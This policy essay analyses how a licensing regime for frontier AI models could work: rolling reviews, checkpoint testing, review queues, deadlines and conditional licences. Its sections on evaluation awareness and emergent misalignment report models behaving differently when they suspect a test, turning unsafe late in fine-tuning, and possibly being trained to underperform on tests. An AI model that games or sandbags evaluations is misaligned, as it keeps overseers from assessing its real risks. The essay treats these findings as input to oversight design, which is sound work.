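Too little caution can also kill people. In *We Need An FDA For Artificial Intelligence*, Javorsky recalls the sedative thalidomide, which caused severe birth defects in at least 10,000 children, mostly outside the United States. The FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had refused to approve it because the company's evidence was inadequate. Javorsky, who works at the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of powerful technology, thinks compulsory testing would stop careful AI developers from losing out to careless ones. She concedes that drug regulation has been expensive. The number of new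 drugs per billion dollars of research fell about eightyfold between 1950 and 2010, and the regulatory burden priced out many smaller companies.

Critics expect an AI licence to favour large companies for the same reason. Salvador would limit the scheme to the largest training projects and subsidise smaller entrants, which would help at first. But training costs fall quickly, so small developers would eventually cross a fixed threshold too.

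Thierer and Chilson's sequel also argues that licensing software that produces speech looks like prior restraint, a government ban on expression before publication, which the US Constitution rarely permits. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) argues instead that approval regulation is constitutional. The law's design would probably matter. A test of whether a model can break into computers should be easier to defend than a judgement about the opinions in its answers. AI Now's experts suggest that a law triggered by a product's sale might raise fewer free-speech problems than one triggered, like drug law, by its marketing.

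Londoño calls FDA-style approval deeply flawed but thinks the government's current improvised approach may be worse, because a formal process would at least have to give reasons and allow appeals.

### Three hard cases

If a developer trains an approved model for a few more days to improve its legal drafting, the nearest equivalent in medicine is a new dose of an approved drug. The FDA can rely on much of the original evidence for a new dose because the molecule is the same. Further training changes the model itself, and it can weaken safeguards unrelated to legal work. Salvador would require a developer that altered a model during certification to repeat a large, representative sample of the tests. For a safety fix after release, the developer would notify the agency, and the model would usually stay in use during any retesting. The old results can't be assumed to hold for the changed model,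 but a quick review is still realistic because many of the tests are automated and cost little to run again.

A law that applied only to marketed models would not cover a model that a company uses only internally. Yet such a model can do damage, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed, and it may help to build its successor. For these models, the FDA's 30-day check before human trials is a closer parallel than its approval to sell a drug. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes something similar for AI. Companies would first notify the government of large training runs, later submit a risk assessment, and might eventually need approval, as they already do for rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments.

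Lorica (2026), in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, is generally wary of new rules, but he finds evaluating internal models before they help develop new ones more practical than banning self-improving AI. He asks who would set the criteria, which again raises the problem of the missing standard. Enforcement would be harder than for a public release because outsiders cannot see the model in use. Salvador would rely partly on protecting employees who report violations.

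The comparison is weakest for a model whose weights are published, so that anyone can download and run it. A drug reaches patients through doctors and pharmacists, and its maker remains responsible for it. A user who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and pass on the altered version, so the version that regulators tested may not be the one that does harm. Salvador's scheme partly allows for this, because evaluators would test a model under the conditions of its planned release. If its weights were going to be published, they would have to retrain the model themselves to find out how dangerous someone else could make it.

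Javorsky thinks open models would be nearly impossible to regulate but notes that only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced ones. A government can review those models before publication if the companies are within its jurisdiction, but it cannot require a foreign developer to submit to review, and people can download that developer's model anywhere.

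## Starting an AI review before the model is finished

A developer can write its safety plan, secure its computers and agree on tests with a regulator long before it finishes training a model. In a rolling review for AI, officials would assess each of these parts as it became ready, much as the EMA assessed vaccine data in cycles while trials were still running. By the end of training, only the work that needs the finished model would remain.

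Training has two main stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous dataset. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, usually by fine-tuning it on example answers and then using reinforcement learning, which rewards good results. During training, the developer saves copies of the model, called checkpoints, which reviewers can test much as they would test a finished model.

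But the developer keeps changing the model after the test. A vaccine maker fixes its product's composition before the large trials begin, so the laboratory data that AstraZeneca gave the EMA in October 2020 still described the vaccine that Europe authorised in January 2021. By contrast, results from an October checkpoint of an AI model may not describe the version released in January. The time a rolling review could save therefore depends on which parts of the developer's submission stay valid while training continues.

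### What can be ready early

The table divides an AI file into parts, with review times invented for illustration. Reviewers read the training plan together with the safety plan.

| Part of the file | Review time | When it can be ready | If training continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety plan and training plan | 10 days | Before training | Stays valid unless the developer changes the plan |
| Security | 10 days | Before training | Stays valid while the systems and the expected abilities stay the same |
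| Test protocols | 5 days | Before training | Stay valid, with additions for unexpected abilities |
| Capability tests on a checkpoint | 15 days | During training, preferably late | Reviewers repeat some of them |
| Final-model tests | 10 days | After training | Reviewers repeat them after any further training |
| Safeguards tests | 10 days | Once the safeguards are finished, though prototypes can come earlier | Reviewers repeat them if the model or the safeguards change |
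| Decision | 5 days | Last | Waits for everything else |

Early guidance should focus on the test protocols. Before training, officials and the developer would agree on which tests count, what results would rule out a release, and how large a change in the model would require repeating the tests. This resembles the meeting at the end of phase 2, where the FDA and a drug company agree on what the last trials must show.

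Companies have already accepted part of this idea. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, sixteen committed to assess their models' risks before and during training, as appropriate, and to give trusted bodies such as governments details that the companies could not publish. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, sets out what companies could share before a training run begins, including the expected start and end dates, the computing power, a description of the data, the abilities the company expects, the security measures, and how many weeks each team of testers will have.

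Reviewers could use this information to plan their tests, for example by preparing more thorough biology tests if the training data include biological sequences. They could also check whether the dates, computing power and amount of data fit the abilities the developer predicts, and ask questions if they do not. Knowing the end date lets a testing agency keep staff free for that week, which Belfield thinks could speed up the evaluation. The agency would not need a checkpoint for this, because the time saved comes from shortening the queue.

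Developers also produce much of the checkpoint evidence for their own use. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, quotes twelve companies' policies. Meta's policy called for a first set of tests on the first checkpoint, and Microsoft's called for tests during pre-training, after pre-training, and before release. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to run light, often automated tests at set points in a model's development, and a full assessment before the model goes on the market.

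### A worked example

If reviewers started only after training ended and did the parts one after another, the illustrative review would take 65 days:

*10 + 10 + 5 + 15 + 10 + 10 + 5 = 65*

If reviewers finished the first four parts before training ended, 40 days of work would be done and 25 would remain. But some checkpoint results would no longer hold. Redoing half of the 15 days of checkpoint tests would add 7.5 days, so the developer would wait 32.5 days after training, half the original wait. If none of the checkpoint results held, the wait would be 40 days.

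Even in that worst case, starting early saves 25 days, because reviewers can read a safety plan, inspect security and settle test protocols without a model. Uncertainty about the science of checkpoints affects only the other 15 days.

An early start would save less time than in this example if the agency had enough staff for separate teams to inspect security and read the safety plan while testers worked on the finished model. A late review would then take 45 days rather than 65. The early start would save between 5 and 20 days, and most of that possible saving would depend on how many checkpoint results still held for the finished model.

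### How well a checkpoint predicts the final model

Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison in *EvoLM*, for which they trained more than 100 small models from scratch. They compared checkpoints from part-way through a long training run with models that had seen the same amount of text in a completed, shorter run. Both then received the same light fine-tuning.

After 40 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), the checkpoint scored 49.1 per cent on general language tasks and the completed model 49.4. But given 16 attempts at each of the easiest problems in a mathematics test, the completed model found a right answer to 18 per cent of them and the checkpoint 9 per cent. The checkpoint had missed the end of training, when adjustments normally get smaller and smaller. A regulator that looked only at the general score would have concluded that the checkpoint was a good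 stand-in for the completed model.

Later training can widen the gap. In another of their experiments, a small model solved 6 per cent of a set of school mathematics problems, and 21 per cent after an added stage of training on mostly mathematical text. Reinforcement learning raised a larger model's average score on mathematics from 22 to 28 per cent. A developer could add a similar stage for hacking or biology after the reviewers' last checkpoint, so the training plan has to list such stages in advance.

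A checkpoint's score also does not fully capture its potential to improve in post-training, according to *No Second Run* (2026). The paper found that the testing method that brings out the best performance can change from one checkpoint to the next. It recommends trying several methods and taking the highest score, which makes sense for dangerous abilities too, although it takes longer.

It is partly possible to predict which problems a new round of post-training will teach a model to solve. *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026) found that the best guide was an existing post-trained version of the same base model. The median correlation between the two versions' gains was 0.50 for one base model and 0.33 for another, where 1 would be a perfect match. A correlation of 0.50 accounts for roughly a quarter of the variation. Such a forecast would help a regulator decide where to look first when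 a developer updates an existing model, but an entirely new model has no earlier version to forecast from.

Researchers can sometimes predict an ability before it appears. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (2026) examined a simple skill, continuing a repeated sequence, in seven series of public models. An internal pattern that the skill depends on always appeared before the skill did. But one very small model partly lost the skill late in training, so testing a checkpoint can also overstate what the finished model will be able to do. Copying sequences is also much simpler than planning a cyberattack, and nobody can yet monitor a comparable precursor for most dangerous abilities.

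Measuring tools built on an early checkpoint seem to stay useful longer than the results they produce. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) tested small predictors that quickly estimate a model's benchmark performance. One kind, trained on an early checkpoint, still worked moderately well on the final model, scoring about 0.75 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Another kind fell from 0.67 to 0.56. An agency could therefore build and debug its tests on a checkpoint. Even if it had to run all of them again on the final model, the second run would go faster.

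Most of these experiments used models far smaller than a frontier model, so the figure of one half in the worked example remains a guess. Regulators could replace it with a measurement by running the same tests on a late checkpoint and on the final model in each of the first several reviews. They would also learn which checkpoint results usually hold for the final model. The test conditions have to match, as *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) advises for tests during reinforcement learning. Otherwise, reviewers cannot tell whether a different result comes from a change in the model or in the test.

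### Behaviour, tools and prompts

A model's behaviour can change faster than its abilities. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes fine-tuning runs on four open models. Some runs used harmless data, and others used data that produces harmful behaviour well beyond the subject of the training. In the harmful runs, the early checkpoints were still safe by the study's definition, but later ones crossed its danger threshold. A reviewer who tested only an early checkpoint would have passed a model that became dangerous later in the same run.

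The researchers also tried to detect the change automatically. One detector found every dangerous checkpoint of the LLaMA model but missed all eight of Qwen's, and it raised a false alarm on all 45 safe checkpoints of Mistral. A better detector classified 96 per cent of checkpoints correctly overall but missed four of Qwen's eight dangerous ones. Reviewers could use detectors like these to decide when to look again, but their accuracy varies too much between models for them to replace tests on the final model.

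A model's abilities can grow after training stops. It can do more when users give it better instructions, let it run code or search the web, or connect it to scaffolding, which is software that breaks a task into steps and feeds the results back to the model. The policies that METR collected mostly require testers to use such aids, and OpenAI's policy treats any single round of tests as a lower bound on what the model may later do. Any pre-release review can underestimate a model's later abilities. This matters more for a checkpoint because the developer may still be building the tools that will accompany the finished product, so final tests should use the tools that users will have.

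### When a model recognises the test

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found that internal activity in all six open models it examined differed between test questions and ordinary conversations. At least 94 per cent of each model's answers contained no sign that it had recognised a test, and whether an answer contained such a sign had little to do with how test-like the prompt looked in the internal activity. Reading a model's answers is therefore a poor way to find out whether it has recognised a test.

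They also followed two of the models through training. The distinction was already present after pre-training, became clearer with fine-tuning, and then stayed about the same. In the larger model, the share of answers showing some sign of awareness rose from under 1 per cent after pre-training to 3 per cent after fine-tuning and 6 per cent in the final reasoning version. So an early checkpoint may react to a test differently from the finished model, and good behaviour at one stage is weak evidence of good behaviour at the next.

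It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *SayDo* (2026) tested models that controlled simulated robots. One of them, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, acted unsafely in 24 per cent of hazardous tasks when its reasoning suggested that it suspected a test, compared with 39 per cent otherwise. But in one case a model reasoned that it was probably in a test, concluded that the testers wanted it to pour a liquid, and poured it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed such suspicions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model then misbehaved more often in some scenarios designed to tempt it.

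Heidari and colleagues report that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model so often produced text stating that it was being tested.

A rolling review could make this worse, because testing during training creates transcripts that may end up in the training data and teach the model what the regulator's tests look like. According to research summarised in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), models that have learned about tests in training may behave more safely in them without ever mentioning that they are being tested. The agency should withhold its transcripts from the developer until the review ends, and reserve some tests for the final model. Similarly, the European Commission's draft rules for its own evaluations would let it require a developer to switch off logging that could track the tests.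 Uuk (2026), of the Future of Life Institute, describes and supports this power in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*.

### Early access in practice

Outside groups already test unfinished models, though usually in the last few weeks before release. miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models* includes three examples. METR received its first checkpoint of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 4 November 2025 and had preliminary findings ten days later. SecureBio, which tests models for biological dangers, assessed two checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in eight days in April 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute received an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its launch.

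Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, compare such periods with the EU code of practice, which considers at least 20 business days appropriate for most evaluations. In one to three weeks, they say, testers can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or rerun those that failed. But over 20 business days, they add, the model may change so much that the testers end up assessing something quite different from what the company releases.

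An early start could ease this conflict. Testers could spend the first weeks using a checkpoint to build tests and find out where the model is strongest, then spend the last weeks on a version the developer has agreed not to change. In the worked example, they would have 15 days with a checkpoint and 20 with the final model and its safeguards. For testers who now get a week, the extra time may matter more than an earlier release date.

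Safeguard testing can also start early. CyberScoop reported that OpenAI worked with the UK institute between May and August 2025 on safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, and gave it prototypes, models without safeguards and internal policy documents. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar arrangement, in which US and UK government testers had access to the company's systems at various stages of development. Early testing finds faults while they are easier to fix and makes late surprises less likely, but the finished safeguards still need their own tests.

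Current US arrangements allow early contact but little early testing. Developers could avoid one wait at the end of the process by asking during development whether the June 2026 order covers their model, but officials reportedly want access to the model only close to launch. In June, before the framework existed, OpenAI showed the government its plans for GPT-5.6 and what the models could do. At officials' request, it then gave access first to a small group of trusted partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026). Such a preview gives officials advance notice but does not replace an assessment of the models.

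Outsiders cannot tell whether the framework includes anything more. The administration withheld key documents about it from the Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit that had sued for them, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Evaluators inside the company

The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* proposes a similar arrangement, with a standing team to oversee developers' safety practices, modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest American banks. The team would check whether a company follows its own safety plan and whether the plan meets federal standards. Other federal staff would test the models.

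ARI wants continuous supervision mainly so that companies keep their promises, but such supervision could also save time. Unlike a visiting team, a resident team would already have secure access, understand the company's systems and know its safety plan when the next model arrived, so it would need to check only what had changed. In the worked example, this would save most of the 20 days for the safety plan and security from the second review onwards, whether or not the agency started early. Evaluators on site would also know when a training run was going badly or had produced an unexpected ability, so they could choose a useful checkpoint instead of waiting for the company to send one.

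Companies have begun to run internal checks that such a team could observe. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. If government evaluators watched that test and saw the raw results, they would later need to repeat only enough of it to catch a company that had run it badly.

Resident teams need a lot of skilled people. ARI thinks the government can maintain the necessary expertise but probably cannot examine every developer continuously as the number of companies and risks grows. ARI would eventually let accredited private organisations do some of the checks. Starting with the few developers that release frontier models often would be most efficient, because a team that handles four reviews a year would only have to set up once.

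### Secrets, workload and independence

The longer outsiders have access, the more chances there are for a leak. A checkpoint without safeguards would be valuable to a thief, and even limited access can reveal a lot. Charnock and colleagues explain that testers who can see the probabilities behind a model's answers may be able to work out its size and design. People who test several companies' models might also unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. If the release date leaked, a rival could bring its own launch forward.

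Methods used in other industries can manage much of this. Testers can query the model through a controlled connection while its files stay on the developer's servers, or work on site with accounts that expire and logs of everything they open. OpenAI says that it already encrypts checkpoints and isolates its most capable models. The June order makes government access subject to rules on confidentiality, cybersecurity and insider risk. Parts of an early review, including the safety plan and the protocols, don't require access to the model. For the most sensitive tests, on-site work seems the better choice despite the inconvenience, because a copy on a second network could also be stolen.

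The extra staff time is harder to avoid. If reviewers redo half of the checkpoint tests, the review in the example takes 72.5 days of work instead of 65. Some models will also never be released. If developers abandoned one in four after the early work, the agency would lose another 40 days of work for every three models it finished reviewing. Europe's regulators lost staff time in the same way when companies entered rolling review too soon.

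An agency can limit the waste by doing early only what it can reuse. It can use security inspections and test protocols for the developer's next model even if this one fails. Automated tests are cheap enough to run at several checkpoints, and specialists can wait until the results suggest that the model is near a dangerous level. Company staff also have to spend time setting up access and answering questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest a single liaison and standard terms to avoid a negotiation before each evaluation.

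Evaluators may also feel pressure to approve the model, a worry that breakthrough designation and rolling review raised for drugs too. That pressure is greater for evaluators who work inside the company every day and may hope for a job there. Uuk notes that the EMA bars experts who worked for the drug industry in the previous three years, while the Commission's draft rules for AI evaluators look back only 12 months and treat past ties as one factor to consider.

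Copying the EMA's rule at once would exclude many of the few people who know how to test a frontier model. Uuk therefore proposes letting evaluators come straight from the companies, if they have no current ties, until August 2028 and tightening the rules afterwards. He would also ban evaluators from joining a developer for 12 months after their work ends. This ban seems more important for embedded teams, because it removes the reward for being lenient. Embedding evaluators also makes it more important to leave the decision to officials who have never advised the developer.

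### When training is short

Early testing saves time only if enough of the training remains. For the checkpoint tests, the saving is:

*days saved = days of testing finished before training ends × share of results that still hold*

In the worked example, the saving is 15 × 0.5, or 7.5 days. A later checkpoint gives better evidence because it will probably resemble the final model more closely, but it often saves less time. If the developer supplies a checkpoint ten days before the end and 70 per cent of the results still hold, the saving is seven days. At five days before the end, perhaps 80 per cent hold, but the saving falls to 5 × 0.8, or four days.

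When a developer updates a model with a few days of post-training, there is almost no time for review to overlap with training. Reviewers would do better to test the finished update and compare it with the previous version, which they have already examined. They can still save the time needed to review the safety plan, security and protocols, since these barely change between updates. For a long training run, a sensible compromise would be to run light automated tests throughout and one thorough set after the last stage that the developer expects to affect dangerous abilities.

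### What has to wait for the final model

The developer must first declare the model finished and stop changing it. Reviewers can record a digital fingerprint of its files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and check it again at release. Without this step, nobody can be sure the released model is the one the agency tested.

Reviewers should then repeat the tests for the most dangerous abilities, even those the checkpoint passed easily, because a mistake there would do the most harm. Uuk argues that evaluators need a version without safeguards as well as the version that users will get. Reviewers also need to repeat the behaviour tests and include some that neither the developer nor the model has encountered. For less dangerous abilities, repeating a sample of the tests may be enough. If the final model's results on that sample differ from the checkpoint's by more than the margin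 in the protocols, reviewers should repeat the whole set.

Testers check safeguards last because they depend on both the model and how the company will sell it. A classifier that worked with a prototype may miss requests that the finished model can interpret, and new tools may create new ways around it. If testers find a serious fault, the developer has to fix it and the testers have to check the fix. Starting early can leave time for this second round of testing, whereas the current 30-day limit leaves little.

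Finally, officials have to read the parts of the file together. They may have approved the company's security months earlier, when the company expected the model to be moderately good at hacking. If the finished model is much better at it, thieves have more reason to steal the model, and the approved security may no longer be adequate.

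## Faster tracks, deadlines and conditional licences for AI

Starting a review early shortens it, but the last tests can only be run on the finished model, and several developers may finish at about the same time. If developers needed a licence to release a frontier model, the agency issuing it would have to decide whose model to test first and what to do when it ran out of time. The agency might also let a developer release a model while some questions were still unanswered, as drug regulators do with conditional approval.

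### Which models should go first

The FDA gives priority to the drugs that could bring patients the largest improvement. For AI, the same rule would favour the models that are best at designing medicines or finding flaws in software. According to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the abilities that speed up drug discovery can also make it cheaper and easier to develop dangerous viruses. The company's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Defenders can use such findings to repair software, but attackers can also use them to break in. Ranking models by benefit would therefore often mean reviewing the riskiest one first.

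The FDA's priority review puts a drug ahead of others and shortens the deadline for reviewing it. Going first does no harm if the tests stay the same, and the danger comes from the shorter deadline. An AI agency could start at once on a model with large benefits and still take as long over the tests as the model's abilities require.

The agency could also choose models for faster review based on how little they have changed, how little they can do, who will use them, or how their developers have behaved. Developers could game all of these criteria.

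The most promising criterion for a faster track is that a model differs only slightly from a licensed one, because reviewers can reuse earlier work. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, calls for clear thresholds for when a new version needs another evaluation. The July version of the FRONTIER Act required a transparency report for each "new or substantially modified" model, according to the Office of Representative Trahan. METR's template for companies' safety plans (2025) has a heading for "similarly safe or safer models".

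A developer could get round such a rule by splitting a large upgrade into small ones. If each update raises a model's score on a hacking test by 8 per cent, the updates may not look substantial individually, but after five the score is 47 per cent higher. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework (2026) proposes that developers publish a new report on a model's risks when it is "materially more capable" than any they have deployed before. That wording would have the same weakness as a trigger for government review, because each small update raises the baseline for the next. The agency should compare every update with the last version that had a full review.

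A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean Ball treats anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the new version. Without such a rule, a company could pay a contractor to retrain a licensed model and treat the result as already approved.

It is reasonable to review a model quickly if it shows low capability in tests, and many small models should need no review. But a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests, or test it without the tools that users will have. The model may also perform differently if it detects that it is being tested. Reviewers can check whether the scores are in line with the computing power and data used to train the model. If the scores look too low, they can briefly retrain a copy to see whether a hidden ability comes back.

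Computing power is harder to fake but a cruder guide to danger. Anthropic's proposal would cover models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research. The company accepts that the computing power needed for a dangerous model may fall, and a threshold based on abilities may then make more sense.

Faster review for defensive use could let a hospital or power company repair its software before attackers get the same model. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, recommends giving trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access first. But a developer can call almost any good coding model defensive, get the quick review, and sell the model to everyone a month later. It would also have a reason to describe its best customers as defenders. A quick licence for defensive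 use should therefore cover only named organisations, with a full review before general release.

A developer's record is the easiest criterion to get wrong. If the agency counts incidents, a company can improve its record by looking for fewer of them. Anthropic told the State Department about the 20 visa applications its model had submitted, and a simple count would have penalised it for the disclosure. The agency could instead ask each developer to predict its model's test results before the review, and score the predictions. Even a good record is weak evidence of a new model's abilities, and newcomers have no record. Boeing had a long record when it misled the FAA about the 737 MAX. At most, a good record should excuse a company from some paperwork.

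The agency should publish its criteria, whichever ones it uses. Sexton argues that decisions based on a developer's relationship with the White House look political even if they are not. He considers GPT-5.5 similar in ability to Fable 5 but doubts that OpenAI would have received the same suspension order after a jailbreak report.

### What priority does to a queue

This example illustrates how much time priority review can save and whose reviews it delays. Suppose one team reviews every model, a new model arrives every 25 days on average, and each review takes an average of 20 days' work. Arrivals are random, so three may come in one month and none in the next. Work times follow an exponential distribution, so most reviews are fairly short, a few are very long, and the time already spent on a review does not help predict how much remains.

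Although the team is busy only 80 per cent of the time (20 ÷ 25), models wait an average of 80 days before anyone starts on them.

To see why, take a model that has just arrived. There is an 80 per cent chance that the team is in the middle of another review, which will last 20 more days on average. That adds 0.8 × 20 = 16 days. The new model must also wait for those already in the queue. If the average wait is *W* days and a model arrives every 25 days, the queue contains *W* ÷ 25 models on average, and each needs 20 days:

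*W = 16 + (W ÷ 25) × 20 = 16 + 0.8W, so W = 16 ÷ 0.2 = 80 days*

Now suppose the agency puts a quarter of the models first, but does not interrupt a review that has begun. A priority model still waits 16 days on average for the current review, plus the time for any priority models ahead of it. Priority models arrive only once every 100 days, so:

*W = 16 + (W ÷ 100) × 20 = 16 + 0.2W, so W = 16 ÷ 0.8 = 20 days*

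The team is doing the same amount of work in a different order, so the average wait over all the models is still 80 days. The other three-quarters have to make up the difference:

*0.25 × 20 + 0.75 × W = 80, so W = 100 days*

Finally, suppose the agency drops priority and adds enough staff to halve the work time to 10 days. The team is then busy 40 per cent of the time, and the current review adds only 0.4 × 10 = 4 days:

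*W = 4 + (W ÷ 25) × 10 = 4 + 0.4W, so W = 4 ÷ 0.6 = about 7 days*

| | Wait for priority models | Wait for other models | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| One queue | 80 days | 80 days | 80 days |
| A quarter go first | 20 days | 100 days | 80 days |
| Work time halved | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |

Giving some developers priority makes others wait longer, while adding capacity shortens the average wait. Capacity has such a large effect because a busy team rarely gets the chance to catch up after several models arrive together. Even cutting the work time per model from 20 days to 18 would reduce the average wait from 80 days to about 46. If the work time stayed at 20 days but developers submitted a model every 22 days instead of every 25, the average wait would rise to 200 days.

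Doubling the staff on a review may not halve the time it takes. If the agency instead used the extra staff as a second team, each review would still take 20 days, but the wait would fall to about 4 days.

Giving priority to reviews that are known to be short can reduce the average wait. If a five-day check of an update goes ahead of a 20-day review, the update's developer waits 20 days less and the other developer waits five days more. This is another reason to use small changes as the criterion for a fast track.

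### What happens when time runs out

A deadline gives developers a date to plan around, but it doesn't make the review team faster. In the one-queue example, 74 per cent of models would still have no decision 30 days after submission. Halving the work time would reduce that share to 17 per cent. The law has to specify what happens to models that have no decision by the deadline.

OpenAI favours automatic release. Under its blueprint, once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before release. It could recommend changes but not block a model. If it missed the legal deadline because it was short of people or hardware, the developer could release the model "without penalty". This would protect developers from indefinite delay and give officials a strong reason to finish on time.

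In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary with the same title as the blueprint, Khan (2026) objects that the requirement would be weakest when CAISI was most overloaded, because models would then reach the market unexamined. Developers could also exploit the rule by answering questions slowly or by submitting a model when they knew the agency was overloaded.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act had a similar gap, though it set no deadline. Sexton points out that nobody had to decide before a launch whether to block the model.

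According to *Certified Safe*, the 1938 US drug law gave the FDA only 60 days to refuse an unsafe drug, and Congress raised this to 180 days in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. The FDA still has just 30 days to object to a first human trial, but that short deadline is easier to defend because the trial starts small and the agency can stop it. By the same reasoning, if an AI agency doesn't object in time, a developer might automatically be allowed to release a model to a few hundred users of a service it controls, but not to the public.

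The opposite rule is automatic refusal, or no release until the agency approves. It prevents unexamined releases, but officials who fear blame can hold a model back without giving a reason, and the developer has no decision to appeal.

One option in Anthropic's framework is nearly the reverse of OpenAI's proposal. If an independent evaluator lacked the time or access to do the job properly, a government agency could fine the developer or stop it from deploying more models until it fixed the problem. That seems fair when the developer hires the evaluator and controls the schedule, as it would under Anthropic's framework, but it would be unfair if government testers had caused the delay.

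Khan's suggestion of a time-limited extension instead of automatic release seems the best of these rules. To keep extensions from becoming routine, the law could make the agency list the unfinished tests, explain the delay publicly and set a new date. A second extension could require a senior official's signature. The clock should stop while the developer answers questions, as the EMA's does, so that the developer gains nothing by stalling. An extension would also relieve some of the last-minute pressure that may explain why drugs approved near a deadline had more safety problems.

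Any extension must have a final date. If that date passes without a decision and the completed tests show no serious danger, a small release on the developer's own servers would be a sensible default. If the tests do show a serious danger, the agency already has grounds to refuse.

### Who pays for the reviewers

Sexton wants Congress to raise CAISI's budget from $15 million to at least $100 million a year. Khan expects computing power to be a smaller problem than staff, because running tests on a finished model costs much less than training one. The agency would have to compete with AI companies' salaries and build secure systems for classified tests. It would also have to recruit from the companies it reviews, since few other people have the skills. Khan notes that OpenAI proposes such hiring without cooling-off periods or rules on conflicts of interest.

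A fixed budget would not keep up if developers released more models, and in the queue example a small increase in submissions more than doubled the wait. Charging a fee for each review would bring in more money as the work increased. Hiring and training would still lag, as they did at the FDA, so the agency should collect some of the money in advance.

The largest developers can afford these sums. Khan counts roughly five of them, so if they split $100 million equally, each would pay about $20 million a year, or 2 per cent of a $1 billion AI research budget, the level at which Anthropic's proposed rules begin. But with so few companies paying, the agency could become dependent on them. Fees should be compulsory and the same whether or not the agency grants a licence, and Congress should cover enough of the budget for the agency to survive a dispute with any one of them.

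Letting each developer hire a private reviewer avoids a government queue but creates a worse conflict of interest. Sexton warns that verifiers paid by the companies they check could become rubber stamps. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the least demanding evaluator. It suggests paying evaluators from a common industry fund, rating them on the rigour of their reasoning, and randomly assigning the best ones to developers.

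Khan questions whether private reviewers are needed. The federal government uses them to check cloud computing services because there are too many for officials to assess. With about five frontier developers, government reviewers could probably start sooner than private ones and would find it easier to stay independent. As companies release more versions, there could still be too many reviews for the government to handle alone, and Khan thinks a mixture of government and private reviewers would then be reasonable.

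### Fixed submission windows

A developer that expects to reach the market a month before its rivals has a reason to cut corners. Fixed submission windows remove much of that advantage. *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, a proposal published online, sets out a yearly calendar:

- On 1 January the regulator raises the limit on the size of training runs, and companies start training models whose plans they have already registered.
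- The regulator treats all models submitted by 30 June as if they had arrived together.
- On 31 December it approves the ones that pass.

A company that finishes in February gains nothing over one that finishes in June, so it can spend the spare months on safety. Companies could also get limited access to each other's models and try to show that those models are unsafe. They would have a good commercial reason to look hard for problems, though the regulator would have to check that they weren't exaggerating. Between testing periods, the regulator's staff would design new tests.

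The drawback is that a model finished at the end of February would wait ten months for approval. At the current pace, its developer might release two or three successors in that time. Some readers of the proposal raised other objections. One expected companies to use powerful models internally without ever submitting them, and feared that the regulator would eventually stop approving anything.

Quarterly windows would be less drastic. In the queue example, three or four models would arrive each quarter, and one team would need about 73 days to test them. If developers finished at random times, each would also wait an average of 45 days for the window to close. The total would be 118 days, compared with 100 days for waiting and review in the ordinary queue. Windows would save time only if developers planned their training to finish just before the closing date, so their main benefit is removing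 the incentive to rush.

Letting developers book review slots would do more to shorten the queue. If models arrived exactly 25 days apart and each review took exactly 20 days, no model would wait. Delays come from irregular arrivals and uneven review times. Developers could book early because they know months ahead roughly when a training run should end. Some would reserve slots they did not need, so the agency should charge a deposit. Training runs also run late, so it should leave a few slots empty. Booking would not discourage a race between developers, but it would suit frequent small updates, which a quarterly window would delay.

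### Licences with conditions

A conditional licence would let a developer release a model within limits while the agency collected more evidence. Salvador's *Certified Safe* proposes a "deployment card" for each model, which would state how the developer may legally release it and which safety measures must continue afterwards. In 2023, the Office of Senator Blumenthal published a plan that similarly made licences depend on risk management, pre-release testing and incident reporting.

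Staged access is the simplest condition. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone at launch, but the government asked for a preview limited to trusted partners. On 8 July 2026 Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, says this made government approval a formal practice. If so, the practice had no published rules, so outsiders could not tell what the preview had to show before it could end.

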